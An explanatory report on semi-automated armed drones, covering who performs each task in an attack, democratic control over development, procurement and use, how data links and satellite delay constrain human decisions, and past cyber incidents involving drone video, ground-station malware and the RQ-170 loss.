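# Semi-automated armed drones and democratic control over their development, procurement and use

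## What semi-automated armed drones are and what democratic control means

A semi-automated armed drone is an armed, uncrewed aircraft that uses software to perform some of the tasks in an attack, while a person keeps at least part of the decision to use force. That person sits at a ground station with computers, displays and antennas. A radio, satellite or cable link carries commands to the drone and returns video and status data.

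The United States experimented with weapons on remotely piloted aircraft in the early 1970s, then dropped the idea for about twenty years. According to *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), a Predator drone first launched a Hellfire missile on 16 February 2001, and armed Predators went to Afghanistan shortly after the attacks of 11 September. By 2021 at least 20 countries had armed drones, though the total depends on what counts as one. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, had earlier given a figure of up to 28 governments in *Increasing Transparency, Oversight and Accountability of Armed Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2017), but its list included several European states only because they had a share in an experimental aircraft.

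### Three kinds of armed drone

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large drone that returns to base after its mission. It is 11 metres long, weighs up to 4,760 kilograms at take-off and can carry eight laser-guided Hellfire missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper*, the basic crew is a pilot, who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who operates the cameras and guides the weapons. Usually one crew near the runway handles take-off and landing, and another crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The Reaper's autopilot can now take off and land by itself, but a human crew must still monitor the flight, a spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*.

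A loitering munition waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes its target, so the press often calls it a kamikaze drone. One example, the HX-2 from the German company Helsing, weighs 12 kilograms. Helsing's product page *HX-2* gives a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top speed of 220 kilometres per hour. In November 2026 the HX-2 and a rival, Stark's Virtus, passed live-fire trials for the German army, which plans to equip its brigade in Lithuania with such weapons from 2027 (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*). Neither weapon has yet completed qualification for service.

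Specialists disagree about whether a loitering munition is a drone. UNIDIR reserves "armed UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle) for aircraft that their owners mean to recover, and Barrie and colleagues prefer "direct-attack munition" for the single-use kind. The distinction matters less for control, because both kinds depend on a data link and divide an attack between people and software.

The small first-person-view drone is the cheapest of the three. Its pilot steers it using live video from an onboard camera, often straight into the target. In *Helsing*, a company profile written for investors, Xu (2025) puts the price at as little as $500 and reports that Russian forces used such drones to destroy five American-made Abrams tanks worth $10 million each. The pilot of a basic model does nearly everything, so a very cheap weapon can leave humans in control of more of the attack than a sophisticated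 one does.

### Who performs each task

Niklas Köhler, a co-founder of Helsing, described an attack by the HX-2 drone to journalists, and UAS Vision republished the account in *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. A separate reconnaissance system first finds a target, and the drone receives a report with coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank in position. The operator gives the launch command. The drone flies to the area without a pilot, and its software looks for an object that fits the report. The operator then confirms that this object is the one to attack. From that point the software works alone, including in the last three seconds, when it must correct for wind, the target's movement and the drone's own speed within milliseconds. Köhler's company sells the drone, and the account covers only an attack that goes to plan.

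The table compares that sequence with a Reaper mission and with an autonomous weapon.

| Task | Remotely piloted (Reaper) | Semi-automated (HX-2 with a working link) | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Pilot, or autopilot under a crew's supervision | Person orders the launch; software flies | Person activates the weapon; software flies |
| Navigation | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Search | Sensor operator | Software, in an area that a person has set | Software |
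| Identification | Crew | Software proposes; operator checks | Software, against a stored target profile |
| Choice of target | Person | Person, in the target report and again at confirmation | Software |
| Release of the weapon, or start of the attack | Person | Person, by confirming the target | Software |
| Final approach | Sensor operator guides the missile | Software | Software |
| Abort | Crew, while the link holds | Operator, if the link holds and the design allows it | Software, or a supervisor where the design allows one |

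The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ..." (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). Flying without a pilot is not enough to meet this definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses almost the same test, according to Outlook India, and explains that sensors in these weapons pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, which software compares with a target profile. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

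In September 2026 the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed on their own description of autonomous weapons. It covers any weapon, or combination of weapons, that can identify, select and engage a target with force without human intervention, according to the Greek site InfoCom's report *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The text is not binding, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had diluted it in the final hours, according to The Straits Times article *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

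Other definitions are much stricter. Barrie and colleagues say a lethal autonomous weapon must carry out a mission in a complex environment with no human support, and must be able to break off an attack that would cause disproportionate civilian casualties. A crude weapon that strikes whatever matches a heat signature would meet the American definition but not this one. A parliament that used the stricter definition to ban autonomous weapons would leave the crude weapon legal.

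### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers describe the operator's role by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack and striking. A weapon with a human in the loop carries out each attack only if a person approves it, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless the person supervising it stops the attack. Some writers add a third category, human out of the loop, for weapons that nobody supervises after activation.

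These are working labels with no agreed legal meaning, as Outlook India notes, and companies use them loosely. Helsing promises a human "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. According to *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (Barone, 2026), Helsing staff spoke of control in the loop at a trade fair in early 2026, while the account of Köhler's briefing puts the operator on the loop. Yet the attack Köhler described needs the operator's confirmation, so by the ordinary meaning the operator is in the loop. The distinction matters because the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons whose operators can only override them, so a drone with a human on the loop can count as autonomous in American terms.

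One aircraft can also change category during a flight. In Köhler's account, the HX-2 has a human in the loop until the operator confirms the target. After that, the human is on the loop at most, and only if the design and the link still allow an abort. It is less clear what happens if the link fails before the operator confirms. Helsing advertises that the drone can "search for, re-identify and engage targets" without a signal, and "re-identify" suggests that a person has already chosen the target. Janes, the defence publisher, paraphrased this as an ability to search for, identify and engage targets after the link breaks. On that reading, the software could choose the target.

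How much an armed drone does without a person depends largely on its owner's settings. Janes reported that Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition for fear of hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. According to Calibre Defence, Helsing could let software make the decision to attack, but leaves it to people for ethical reasons. Both limits are policies, which can be changed faster than the aircraft itself.

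The problem extends beyond one company. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode. Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon, usually flies with preprogrammed objectives, but it can circle for up to two and a half hours, so the law journal WJLTA (2021) places it between the upper levels of autonomy. A longer wait gives the situation on the ground more time to change after the last human decision.

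Software can make only the final choice in a drone strike and still determine what is hit. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then chose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The finding is based on wreckage and on accounts from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed it.

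### Democratic control and its three objects

Democratic control is the power of elected institutions, courts and an informed public to set limits on armed force, check that the armed forces keep to them, and impose consequences when they do not. UNIDIR divides the checking into transparency, oversight and accountability. Transparency gives outsiders enough information to have a say in decisions and judge them afterwards. Oversight tests whether officials comply. Accountability adds penalties, remedies for victims and a duty to prevent the same wrong from recurring.

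Armed drones put particular strain on these checks, partly because a government that risks no pilots has less to explain to its voters. Kim Won-soo, a senior UN disarmament official, warned in 2015 that the small risk to operators can lower the political threshold for using force, and that drones tempt covert services to act without proper oversight.

Institutions have four tools: money, law, information and sanction. They can apply them to three objects, namely development, procurement and use.

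Legislatures can control which weapons a state develops through statutes and research budgets, defence ministries through internal rules, and government lawyers through the weapons review, a legal check before a state adopts a new weapon. The executive makes many of these decisions itself. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials, none of them elected, to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode don't need this approval, so a drone's classification determines how closely senior officials examine it. International rules may add little control over development, because references to design and development were dropped from the UN text of September 2026 during the negotiations, as Human Rights Watch noted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with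 Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Procurement concerns what a state buys and on what terms. Parliaments and their committees have the most control here because they approve the spending. The German parliament must approve every military contract above €25 million, according to the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság in *Az ukrán fronton tesztelik a fegyvert, amire a németek várnak* (2026). The defence ministry planned to spend €4.4 billion on loitering munitions, but in February 2026 a parliamentary committee used this power to cap the spending at €1 billion and required the ministry to report on its purchases before parliament approves more, as Infostart reported in *Drónokkal erősít a Bundeswehr* (2026).

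How much a reporting duty helps democratic control depends on what the reports disclose. Höller writes that after the November trials, the German procurement office announced that both weapons had passed but did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. Members of parliament may have received these figures in confidence, but the public did not and so cannot use them to judge the purchase.

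Democratic control over use concerns when a government authorises force and who answers for it. Governments and commanders authorise it, in some countries only with parliament's consent. Courts, military prosecutors and parliamentary inquiries can examine what happened, and only they can impose sanctions based on what they find. All of them need information. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, and the new text refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This is a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. An official told Bloomberg that a human always stays in the loop for critical decisions. The Pentagon did not publish the document, although it is unclassified, so citizens can check that assurance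 only against an edition from 2018.

Decisions about a drone's development and procurement limit what institutions can later do about its use. A commander can forbid an autonomous mode only if operators can switch it off, which depends on the drone's design and the purchase contract. Software updates can also change a drone after it has been approved. Helsing offers updates over the air, so a drone may behave differently a year after a committee approved it. The Pentagon's rules provide for a new review when the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially, but a parliament that votes once on a contract gets no second review unless it writes one into the terms.

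### The link as weak point and means of control

All this control over a drone in flight runs through the data link, which an enemy can attack. Army Recognition lists continuous radio control among the weaknesses that electronic warfare has repeatedly exploited in Ukraine. Three people told Bloomberg that jamming near the front there had cut the connection between Helsing's drones and their operators; the Bulgarian newspaper Trud carried the report in *Украйна спира разширяването на поръчките за дронове на Helsing*. According to German ministry data cited by Világgazdaság, however, Helsing's HX-2 reached its target in 5 of 14 missions in Ukraine, and most of the failures were due to technical faults. Helsing objects that so few flights prove little.

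Armies respond to jamming by giving a drone's software tasks that used to depend on the link to its operator. A former Pentagon official argues in War on the Rocks that the disruption of remotely piloted systems in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons a necessity. A drone can resist jamming without being autonomous, since it can navigate without a signal and still wait for a person's approval before it attacks. But that approval has to reach the drone. If the link is down, the drone must either abandon the attack or continue without approval, and if it continues, nobody can call it back. The only human limits left are those people set in its software and orders before launch. Elected institutions that want a say in such an attack must decide beforehand whether a drone may finish it without a link, against which targets, and for how long after the last human decision.

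## How the aircraft, the data link and the ground station work together

How much a person can decide while a drone is flying depends on how much the data link can carry and how quickly. The aircraft is only part of the equipment needed. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), a Reaper unit cost $56.5 million in 2011 prices, which covered four aircraft with their sensors, ground control stations and a satellite link.

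### The parts of the system

A flight computer keeps the aircraft steady. Many times a second it reads gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration, and adjusts the control surfaces or the speed of the rotors. One or more such computers also coordinate the engine, the electrical system and the radios (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025, *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*). A barometer measures altitude and a compass measures heading. A satellite-navigation receiver works out the drone's position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Crews check these sensors and set up the data link before every launch (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*).

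Satellite navigation is separate from a satellite data link. The navigation receiver only receives signals, while the data link carries messages both ways. Defence24's *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones* draws this distinction for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. A drone that loses its Starlink connection may still find its way by satellite navigation or onboard sensors, but its operator can no longer see through its camera or change its orders. If a drone loses satellite navigation but keeps the link, a pilot with live video can steer by landmarks.

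The Reaper's main sensor unit combines an infrared camera, a daylight television camera and a camera that amplifies faint light. It also has a laser that measures distance and marks targets for guided weapons. The crew can watch the video from each camera separately or merge the videos.

Computers on the aircraft and in the ground station encrypt everything before sending it, scrambling it with a secret key so that only a receiver with the right key can read it. A well-designed system also lets the receiver check that a command comes from the crew. Yu and colleagues warn that the wireless links between drones and their command centres are not secure by default, for historical reasons. Encryption does not prevent jamming, because an enemy can drown out a signal without being able to read it.

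For a first-person-view drone, the ground station can be a pair of video goggles, a hand controller and an antenna. Large drones need much more equipment. In the 1990s, the satellite equipment for one Predator ground station took up two military trucks, two trailers with antennas and two diesel generators, according to Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, a US Air Force planning document. Barrie and colleagues conclude from the second Libyan civil war that destroying ground stations is one way to seriously weaken an opponent's drone operations.

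### A command out and a video frame back

A pilot in Nevada can turn a Reaper left over the Middle East by moving a stick. A computer in the ground station turns the movement into a short digital message and encrypts it. The message travels by cable to a satellite terminal, where a dish antenna transmits it to a satellite. The satellite amplifies the signal and sends it down to the aircraft, whose dish swivels to stay pointed at the satellite. A receiver decrypts the message and passes it to the flight computer, which works out how far to move the control surfaces and corrects for the wind.

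Video takes the same route in reverse. A computer on board compresses each camera image because the link lacks the bandwidth for the full picture, then encrypts and transmits it. Equipment on the ground decrypts and rebuilds the image for the crew's screens. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* explains that the pilot needs video from the nose of the aircraft as well as surveillance video, plus data such as wind speed, location and direction.

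Video takes much more data than commands, so the capacity of the link from the aircraft to the ground station limits what a crew can see. In the 1990s, the Predator's direct radio link carried 4.5 megabits per second and 30 frames of video per second. Its satellite link carried about a third as much data and seven frames per second. Links have improved since then, but engineers still have to trade image quality against capacity.

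The Predator's satellite link relied on a narrow "spot beam" about 1,500 nautical miles (2,800 kilometres) across, and both the aircraft and the ground terminal had to be inside it. A terminal in Nevada could not share a beam with an aircraft over Afghanistan, so a crew in the United States needed a relay station much closer to the aircraft, connected to them by cable. The relay at the American air base in Ramstein, Germany, later became the subject of a German court case.

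### Why two crews fly one aircraft

Near the airfield, the Reaper uses a line-of-sight radio link, which works only if nothing blocks the path between the antennas. Air Combat Command put the Predator's range on this link at about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres), while CorpWatch gives about 170 miles (270 kilometres) for the Predator and Reaper. The curve of the Earth sets an upper limit. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's altitude in metres, or about 355 kilometres at 7,500 metres. Hills, transmitter power and the antenna reduce the range in practice.

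Beyond the range of the direct radio link, the crew must use a satellite. The Royal Air Force's new Protector drone flew more than 2,000 nautical miles from England to Cyprus in about 13.5 hours, according to the service's *RAF Protector Makes First European Transit*. That distance is about twenty times the range of the Predator's direct radio.

Satellite links are poorly suited to landing a drone by hand, so large drones have usually needed a second crew near the runway. McCann's *It takes a team to fly a Predator*, an Air Force article about a squadron in the Middle East, describes how the crew in the United States flew the Predator back to the airspace near the base at the end of a mission, and the local crew then took control and landed it. A pilot in the squadron said the satellite delay was "not optimal" for take-off and landing.

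Because of the delay, one crew has to be near the runway. The U.S. Air Force says it keeps the other crew in the United States so that fewer people have to deploy, commanders can control flights over different regions from one place, and supply is simpler. As a result, a single strike can involve several countries. CorpWatch gives the example of Djibouti, where local crews launched drones for operations over Somalia and Yemen while crews in the United States flew them.

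Automatic take-off and landing is now ending this division of labour. According to the U.S. Air Force, a crew at Nellis Air Force Base used a satellite link in July 2021 to taxi and launch a Reaper at another base 55.6 miles away. Munguia writes in *SLR*, another Air Force article, that the service eventually intends to stop all manual take-offs and landings. Most Reaper crews had never launched or landed the aircraft themselves, so the change required new training.

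According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Reaper deployment used to need about 55 maintainers, along with ground stations and antennas, but exercises have shown that ten people and a pallet and a half of equipment can be enough. This change may matter more politically than technically, because a parliament that monitors military operations by asking how many troops are abroad would see a much smaller number for the same armed aircraft. With the smaller team, the aircraft would also depend on its satellite link from the runway onwards.

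### What a delay of half a second means

Large drones have mostly used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at an altitude of 35,786 kilometres. A command travels up to the satellite and back down, a distance of about 71,600 kilometres if the satellite is directly overhead, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The returning video takes another 0.24 seconds, so a pilot waits at least 0.48 seconds to see the effect of a command, even with a better radio.

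Light travels through undersea cable at about two-thirds of its speed in space, so 10,000 kilometres of cable would add 0.05 seconds to the delay in each direction. Compression, encryption and network equipment add further delay, which varies from system to system.

A car driving at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres in 0.48 seconds. If processing brought the total delay to 1.5 seconds, the car would cover about 21 metres. An operator who aimed at the car on the screen would be aiming at a place it had already left. A Reaper at its cruising speed of 230 miles per hour also flies nearly 50 metres in 0.48 seconds.

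Because of the delay in the data link, some tasks have to be automatic even when people make every decision about force. A pilot whose corrections arrive half a second late cannot steady the aircraft in a gust of wind, so the flight computer has to do it. Take-off and landing need either an autopilot or a crew with a direct radio link. To follow a moving car, the operator marks it on the screen, and software on the aircraft compares each new image with the last one and turns the camera to keep the car in view. The delay does not affect this tracking because the corrections are made on board.

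Because of the delay, Air Combat Command at first limited satellite control of the Predator to the flights to and from its operating area. Crews now fly entire combat missions by satellite, which automation helps make possible.

None of these functions selects a target, but tracking deserves more attention from legislators than the others. Keeping a camera on a car takes much of the same software as steering a weapon into it. A ministry that buys tracking to deal with delay may later need only a software change to add terminal guidance, which steers the drone to its target without further commands.

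Delay also limits how late a person can stop an attack. If a child runs into view while a missile is in flight, the image reaches the operator after 0.24 seconds, the operator needs perhaps half a second to react, and the command to steer the missile away takes another 0.24 seconds to reach the aircraft. By then about one second has passed, or about two if processing brings the system's total delay to 1.5 seconds. Even with a perfect link, nobody in the ground station can stop the attack in the last second or two before impact.

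Satellites in low orbit largely remove the delay. A signal takes less than 0.004 seconds to travel up to a satellite at 550 kilometres and back down, although routing through the network adds to this. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has flown one with such a link and reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that early tests showed much less delay and that the link can serve all phases of flight.

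### How small drones stay connected

Small drones cannot carry a Reaper's satellite dish, and their users in Ukraine have tried almost every other kind of connection. The table compares five of them. The signal travel times are calculated minimums, and processing the video usually takes much longer.

| Link | Reach | One-way travel time | Resistance to jamming | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
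| Ordinary radio | About 15–30 km | 0.1 milliseconds over 30 km | Low | None during the flight |
| Relay aircraft | From the border or front line to Kyiv | 1 millisecond over 300 km, plus processing at each relay | Higher, since messages can change route | Relay aircraft must stay in the air |
| Mobile network | Wherever there is good coverage | Depends on the network | Hard to single out, but operators can slow or cut the service | Mobile operator, sometimes the enemy's own |
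| Low-orbit satellite internet | Hundreds of kilometres | About 4 milliseconds | High | Satellite company and its government |
| Optical fibre | 30–50 km, with 100 km reels on sale | 0.25 milliseconds over 50 km | Complete, as there is no radio signal | Fibre suppliers, mainly in China |

A relay reaches farther than an ordinary radio largely because it is higher. By the same horizon formula, a drone that descends to 25 metres to attack has a radio horizon of about 20 kilometres, and trees and buildings shorten it further. A relay aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 225 kilometres.

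*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia steers attack drones over Kyiv through a mesh network, in which every radio can pass messages on to several others. The chain starts at ground stations near the front line or the borders of Russia and Belarus and continues from drone to drone. In September 2026, Russia released video of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above the building, relayed the signals and filmed the attack. The link worked despite electronic warfare systems around the city. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, calls the underlying method 15-year-old consumer technology, but it is hard to make it work over long distances while everything is moving.

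Drones that use mobile networks need no relay aircraft, because the masts are already there. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked five airfields inside Russia with more than 100 drones, which received instructions and sent back images over mobile networks. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* (2026) summarises a study by the telecoms company Enea of how Russian drones also came to use these networks. In late 2023, Russian drones used local SIM cards to report their positions. By early 2024 they were sending video, and later that year some also received commands this way.

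Russia has since combined mobile links with larger carrier drones. The carrier takes a first-person-view drone to an area with strong coverage and releases it, and an operator inside Russia flies it for the last few minutes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian 'mothership' drones prompt Ukraine to weigh passport requirement*. Such a drone appears on the mobile network as a phone. Mediasat's *Lithuanian SIM cards found in Russian attack drones* (2026) reports that eight prepaid cards from a Lithuanian operator turned up in drones launched at Ukraine in 2025. Someone had bought and activated them before Lithuania required users to register.

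Defending against these drones means interfering with mobile networks that civilians use. Ukraine's chief of the general staff announced in 2025 that the country would reduce the quality of 4G and 5G connections in some areas during attacks, and Russia has often shut off mobile internet altogether, as HotNews.ro's *Restricții la telefonia mobilă în timpul atacurilor cu drone rusești* reported. Ukraine has also considered requiring a passport to buy a SIM card. Beskrestnov said that parliament would have to pass a new law for this and that it would be politically unpopular.

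An optical fibre link avoids both radio jamming and reliance on a mobile operator. The drone unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line, which carries commands and clear video. Russia first used such drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. They reach more than 30 kilometres, and one Ukrainian model reaches about 40. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Russia began fielding versions with a range of up to 50 kilometres in late 2025. A Chinese company now offers 100-kilometre reels on the Russian market (Safronov, 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*).

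Fibre-optic drones weaken the argument that jamming forces armies to hand attacks to software, because their pilots can keep control until impact in places where ordinary radio fails. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these models made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The argument is stronger for targets beyond the length of the cable. Cost matters too, as fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre. The cable for a 30-kilometre flight can therefore cost almost $1,000, twice the price of a basic first-person-view drone. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that some manufacturers are turning to wireless control and to Starlink terminals that cost about $300.

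Starlink gives small drones a fast, long-distance connection that is hard to jam. It also gives whoever runs the network influence over the war. In February 2026, after Russia had put Starlink terminals on attack drones, SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals, and the network disconnected the rest (Bereziuk, in *Ukraine will begin verifying Starlink terminals*). SpaceX also made terminals in Ukraine restart if they moved faster than 90 kilometres per hour for two minutes.

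Eight months later, a speed limit affected Ukraine's forces, which use Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces. On the night of 13–14 October, terminals began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour, without warning. One Ukrainian corps reported interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). At those speeds, a drone travels between 300 and 670 metres before its operator regains control. The limit was lifted on 24 October but was back by 12 November. It hardly affected short-range drones with ordinary radios.

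*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two Ukrainian military sources who said that by late November the speed limit applied only over Ukrainian territory that Russia occupies. The army lost very large numbers of drones on some missions and cancelled others. One of the sources inferred from the shape of the restricted area that the limit was a political decision. That is plausible, since a technical fault would be unlikely to follow the front line, but the shape does not show who made the decision.

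Those involved give contradictory accounts. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, says that the US government owns and controls Starshield and sets any limits. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio says that Musk decides Starlink's speed and access under a commercial contract. According to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, but a senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. SpaceX says that nothing has changed.

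Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's elected president, could not find out who was limiting his army's drones. He told the BBC that his inquiries were like ping pong, with each side referring him to the other, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield restrictions still hampering Ukraine's drone defenses, Zelensky tells BBC*. A group of Republican and Democratic members of the US Congress has demanded a full explanation from both the administration and SpaceX.

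## Why dependence on links and software exposes drones to cyber attack

The Ukrainian drones lost their Starshield connection in October 2026 without any enemy jamming. An armed drone is one computer in a network, and anyone who can reach another part of that network, or the signals between the parts, may be able to affect the weapon. Dyson (2025), in *Physical Manifestations of Ambiguity*, calls the drone a cyber-physical system, a machine whose software acts directly on the physical world. A false number in its flight computer can crash the aircraft or send it into another country.

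### What an attack can damage

Security specialists classify attacks by whether they damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A drone system loses confidentiality when an outsider can read its information, for example by watching its video. It loses integrity when it accepts false data or commands, and availability when the link, navigation or ground station stops working.

Enemies who watch a drone's video can hide or move, but the crew still decides whether to attack. If the link fails, the crew can no longer do so, but usually notices at once because the screen freezes. False data can weaken human control more because the crew may not notice it. An operator who approves an attack based on a false position has formally made the decision, but for a different place from the one the drone would strike.

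| Point of exposure | What can go wrong | Property at risk | General defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | An enemy watches the video, drowns the signal in noise or imitates the crew's commands | All three | Encryption, proof that commands come from the crew, a second kind of link |
| Navigation receiver | Noise blocks the satellite signal, or a false signal gives a wrong position | Integrity, availability | Encrypted signals, comparison with motion sensors and cameras |
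| Ground station | Malware arrives on a portable drive or through a connected network | All three | Separate networks, checks on drives, monitoring |
| Operators | Someone steals or guesses a password | Confidentiality, integrity | A second proof of identity, narrow access rights |
| Software updates | A false update changes how the drone or its planning software works | All three | Digital signatures, tests before installation |
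| Suppliers | A part or program has a hidden function, or the supplier ends its support | All three | Inspection of parts and code, a second supplier |
| Satellite provider | The network fails, or its owner or a government restricts it | Availability | A second network, guarantees in the contract |

An intruder can use one weak point in a system to reach another. In August 2026 China's Ministry of State Security described an intrusion into a large Chinese company's platform for inspection drones, which fly over mobile networks. The intruders got around the login and viewed flight logs and equipment lists. The ministry warned that weak passwords and unpatched software can also let attackers issue flight commands, according to Global Times' *China’s MSS warns of foreign spy attacks targeting networked drones*. These were civilian drones, and the state-run newspaper named neither the company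 nor the suspected country.

### Electronic warfare and intrusion

Electronic warfare acts on radio signals. A jammer has to be close and strong enough to disrupt them, and its effect ends when someone switches it off or the drone flies out of range. A cyber intruder changes data or programs inside a computer. The intruder can do this months before a flight and from another continent, and the change stays in place until somebody finds it.

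Spoofing is both electronic warfare and cyber attack, because the attacker transmits a radio signal to feed false data to a computer. Yu and colleagues therefore class it as an attack on how the drone functions, and jamming as an attack on its communications. An attacker can also combine methods. Shrestha and colleagues note that jamming can break the connection between a drone and its controller, after which an attacker may try to connect a different controller. This attempt should fail if the drone checks who is sending its commands.

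A unit at the front can respond to jamming by changing frequency, switching to optical fibre or leaving more of the attack to software, but it cannot repair a supplier's compromised update server. Protection against intrusion depends mostly on decisions that officials and companies make during development and purchase, when a parliament can still influence them.

### Drone video on insurgents' laptops

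Militants in Iraq captured live video from US drones with SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program designed to record music, films and other satellite downloads. In December 2008 American forces captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained drone video, and in July 2009 they found more recordings on other laptops. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in December 2009, and a defence official confirmed its report, according to AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009). Officials had no evidence that militants had taken control of a drone.

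The militants could watch because the military had not encrypted the video. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* summarises the Journal's explanation that Predators used some proprietary communications equipment that did not work easily with common encryption systems, and that adding encryption would have raised the price and delayed deployment. The military had known about the weakness since the 1990s but assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it.

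The intercepted video could show militants which buildings and roads the Americans were watching, even though nobody had broken into a computer. Dale Meyerrose, who had worked on fielding the drones in the 1990s, said there had been "no hacking" and compared the militants to criminals listening to police radio.

One official told reporters that the problem had been "taken care of". According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds*, other officials said the same day that the military was still working to encrypt all its drone video, and that this would take a long time because there were at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations. A member of Congress who heard only the first official would have thought the work was finished.

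### Malware at a drone base

On 15 September 2011 the US Air Force detected malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predators and Reapers. Wired magazine first reported the infection in October. Its unnamed sources described a keylogger, a program that records every key a user presses, and said that technicians had repeatedly failed to remove it (Hennigan, 2011, in *Combat drones’ computer systems reportedly infected with virus*).

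Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) gave a milder account, describing a common program that steals login details and was not designed to send out data or video. The infected computers supported missions and were part of the ground control system, but they were separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft.

Wired and the Air Force agree that malware reached computers at the base and that missions continued, but what the program did remains in dispute. Wired's sources were anonymous, while the Air Force had examined the program but also had a reason to play down the danger. Shrestha and colleagues nevertheless state as fact that it was a keylogger. Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports* (2011) pointed out that the Air Force had not said whether it had removed the malware.

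How the malware got in matters more for today's drones than what type of malware it was. The Air Force found it on portable hard drives that it had approved for moving data between systems, and the infected network was stand-alone. Separating a network from the internet offers limited protection if people have to carry maps, mission plans and updates to it by hand.

### The drone that Iran obtained

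In December 2011 Iranian television showed an almost undamaged RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. It had come down near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside Iran. The United States acknowledged the drone was its own, but the cause of its loss is still disputed.

The most detailed explanation in Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* came from an Iranian engineer whose name the newspaper withheld. He said Iranian specialists jammed the data link, which made the drone switch to autopilot. They then sent false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran while its computer registered the location as its base in Afghanistan. He said the altitudes of the two places differed by a few metres, which caused the damage to the drone's underside that banners had hidden on television.

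US officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft intact. A former US Navy specialist in electronic warfare told the newspaper that redirecting a drone in this way was "certainly possible". Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, reports that other navigation specialists thought it technically possible but were not confident it had happened. Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, doubted the story, and an unnamed American official called it "ludicrous".

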